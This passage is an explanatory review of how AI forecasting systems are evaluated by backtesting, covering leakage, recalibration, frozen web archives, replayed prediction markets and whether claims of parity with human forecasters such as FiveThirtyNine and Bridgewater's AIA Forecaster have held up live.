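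Starting the test period at a model's release date is much safer, but it shortens the period, so the questions are fewer and shorter-range. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know.

### FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd

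In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot searches for articles, lists reasons an event might or might not happen, corrects for sensational news coverage, and then gives a probability. They tested it on 177 past Metaculus questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
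|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after recalibration | 0.0934 |

Phan and colleagues argued that the comparison was valid because the bot had only the information available to the human forecasters. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and they restricted the articles by date. By "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as a crowd, since crowds beat most individuals. Their announcement reported accuracy of 87.7% for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. They also listed weaknesses, including poor forecasts on very recent events and sometimes inconsistent probabilities.

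The bot was ahead only after Platt scaling, a recalibration that Phan and colleagues did not apply to the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which discloses that the company sells competing forecasts, suggests asking whether the bot would still win if both sides were recalibrated the same way. Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065 and left it 0.0018 ahead, so the crowd would have drawn level with just over a quarter of the same improvement.

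A sample of 177 questions is also too small to tell these scores apart. If the difference between the bot's and the crowd's scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.011, which is much larger than either the bot's deficit before recalibration or its lead afterwards.

Leakage is a more serious problem. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion of the announcement, a reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked the "last updated" dates on pages, so the bot may have rejected that one. El Lahib and colleagues found that those dates can be wrong too. One page "last updated" in 2020 mentioned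 Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Halawi reran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. On the same assumption about the standard deviation, that deficit is more than six standard errors. He also found that GPT-4o knew who had become speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. Some readers wanted an independent check of his rerun. The rerun was also a backtest, but leakage would have helped the bot, so it cannot explain why the bot lost. The evidence is therefore against the claim that FiveThirtyNine matched the crowd.

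### The AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters

The evidence for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is much stronger. On questions from two ForecastBench rounds, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Alur and colleagues claim only statistical parity, and describe their work as the first to verifiably reach expert level at scale. They treated leakage as a central problem, built a system to detect it, and found it in 1.65% of search results.

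A leak rate of 1.65% per search result can mean a much higher rate per question. If the system read 50 results for each question, and each result had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, 56% of questions would have at least one leak. The true share is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, and many leaks would not reveal the answer.

Leakage could easily explain the observed lead of 0.003, because a system that was really tied would have needed to find the answers to only about 3% of the questions. To hide a true deficit of 0.010, it would have needed the answers to about 11%. Leakage would therefore have to be much more common than was measured to hide a large deficit.

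Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, where leakage was impossible, on 64 markets between 15 and 26 August 2025. The system scored 0.1002, but they acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the margin of error would be about 0.037. The test included no superforecasters. It also cannot confirm the backtest score of 0.108, because the questions were different and markets that close within days are often nearly settled.

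In the live work, the system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search, so searching must have found useful news and not just leaked answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* judges this study the most careful of the parity studies but does not accept it as proof of parity.

### Frozen archives

The most thorough fix is to save the web pages before the outcome is known. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* for 1,417 questions that their employer, FutureSearch, asked in October 2025 and that resolved by the end of that year. Each question has an archive of about 10,100 pages, and the agents can search only those.

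The table gives Brier scores for four agents that did their own research in the archive, and for the same models when they had to use a research summary prepared in advance.

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude came first only when it did its own research, so its lead came from finding better evidence, not from judging the same evidence better. A live contest could hardly separate these two skills because the news keeps changing. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several methods, scored 0.119 on the 1,367 questions where it could be compared with Claude, and led Claude by 0.011 (interval 0.006 to 0.017).

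The archive also let experienced human forecasters review Claude's reasoning in 130 of its worst forecasts, and they found serious errors of judgment in 24. In one case, Claude gave a 72% chance of a national strike at Nigerian universities because a union leader had said there would be "no going back". FutureSearch's system gave 30%, treating the statement as a bargaining position, and no qualifying strike took place. Reviewers who know the outcome can see errors that were not obvious beforehand. To limit this, Liptay and colleagues included questions where the better system had done well with the same archive, and kept only errors that Claude repeated on a second run.

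Knowledge from training can still leak into forecasts when the pages are frozen. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, so Liptay and colleagues left it out. Search rankings can also leak information, and El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's original 2025 version used live Google rankings to order its saved pages.

The later version that FutureSearch describes has 1,907 questions and enforces the date limit on the server, so no search tool can return a document from after that date. FutureSearch also compares systems in pairs, subtracting one score from the other on each question before averaging. When it ran one model with two different sets of research software, the scores had a correlation of 0.91 across questions. At that correlation, a paired comparison needs only 9% as many questions as a comparison on two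 separate sets of questions. FutureSearch measured its system's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 as 0.010, plus or minus about 0.003. Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, differed by only 0.0005, which cannot be distinguished from zero even with this many questions.

### Replayed markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays past Polymarket markets using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Its server checks when each document was created and returns nothing from after the simulated date. Traders set the market price on that date without knowing the outcome, so this design could support a fair comparison with human forecasts.

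Their main results instead compare nine small open-weight models with and without the archive. Searching it improved the Brier scores of eight of them. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, had the largest relative improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive improved forecasts about sports and awards but worsened those about entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs do not, but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that they would.

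The way Ye and colleagues chose their 216 markets probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. They kept only markets where the archive strongly supported the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose the evidence points to Yes in 100 markets, and 80 of them resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 80% for each has a Brier score of 0.16. If researchers discard the 20 markets that resolved No, that score improves to 0.04, and an overconfident forecaster who says 100% gets a perfect 0. Freezing the archive cannot correct this, because the researchers used the outcomes to choose the questions.

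*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays the buy and sell orders from four Kalshi episodes to test trading software, including the effect of fees.

### Ranking AI systems and comparing them with people

Backtests are better suited to ranking AI systems than to comparing them with people. If two systems use the same archive and neither was trained on later events, any remaining fault in the questions affects both and largely cancels in the difference between their scores. Paleka and colleagues accept that rankings may still be correct despite some faults, but warn that some systems can exploit those faults more than others.

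A system that searches harder will also find more leaks. Suppose two systems would score 0.120 and 0.130 without leaks, where lower is better, and a page revealing the answer exists for 10% of the questions. If the better system finds a fifth of these pages and the worse one finds them all, their scores will be 0.1176 and 0.1170, and the worse system will rank first. Claude's advantage in research suggests that such differences in finding leaks are realistic. Newer models can gain an undeserved lead in the same way if their training data run closer to the test period.

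Leakage does not cancel out when an AI system is compared with people, because it helps only the AI. A backtest in which the AI system loses is therefore stronger evidence than one in which it ties. FutureSearch notes that Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, and any leakage would mean that the true gap was wider. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but did significantly worse than experts. If outcomes leaked, the models' apparent win over the crowd is doubtful, but their loss to the experts still stands.

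An archive can also put the AI system at a disadvantage, because human forecasters had the whole internet and the system may have only Reddit or a few thousand saved pages. Many backtests have no human forecasts to compare with.

A backtest could support a fair comparison between people and a model if the people forecast the same questions at the simulated date, the archive dated from that time, and the developers released the model before the questions opened. Few existing backtests meet all three conditions.

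### Whether backtest results have held up live

FutureSearch reports that its backtest rankings track rankings on live questions, though its post gives no figure for the agreement. The bot it developed using backtests ranked first of 163 in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament when the company wrote the post, while the season was still running. Foresight-32B, which Lightning Rod Labs trained on past events, scored 0.179 in a backtest against 0.211 for a much larger model (lower is better), and later ranked first for sports on Prophet Arena's live leaderboard.

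These examples show that backtesting can produce good live forecasters, but companies are more likely to publicize successes than failures. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, developers who do not backtest have also stayed competitive. In one failure, Metaculus tuned a prompt to match the community prediction. The new prompt beat the original in development but earned 2.76 points per question in the live fall 2025 tournament, compared with 4.71 for the original.

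Rankings of individual models may not carry over to live contests either. GPT-5.4 was third of four in Liptay and colleagues' backtest, yet nearly all the best-placed developers in Metaculus' spring 2026 survey had used it. The software around the model may explain the difference. FutureSearch found that GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change in Anthropic's at a comparable setting. Because a backtest tests each model with particular software, a developer who uses different software may get a different ranking.

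Claims that AI matches human forecasters have held up less well. Phan and colleagues announced crowd-level accuracy in September 2024, but the community prediction beat a team of the best bots in early 2025. Alur and colleagues claimed parity with superforecasters in November 2025. Four months later, the best systems on ForecastBench's live leaderboard were 0.017 behind, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not report likely parity until July 2026. The AIA Forecaster may have been ahead of those systems, but its backtest cannot establish that and its live test was too small to do so.
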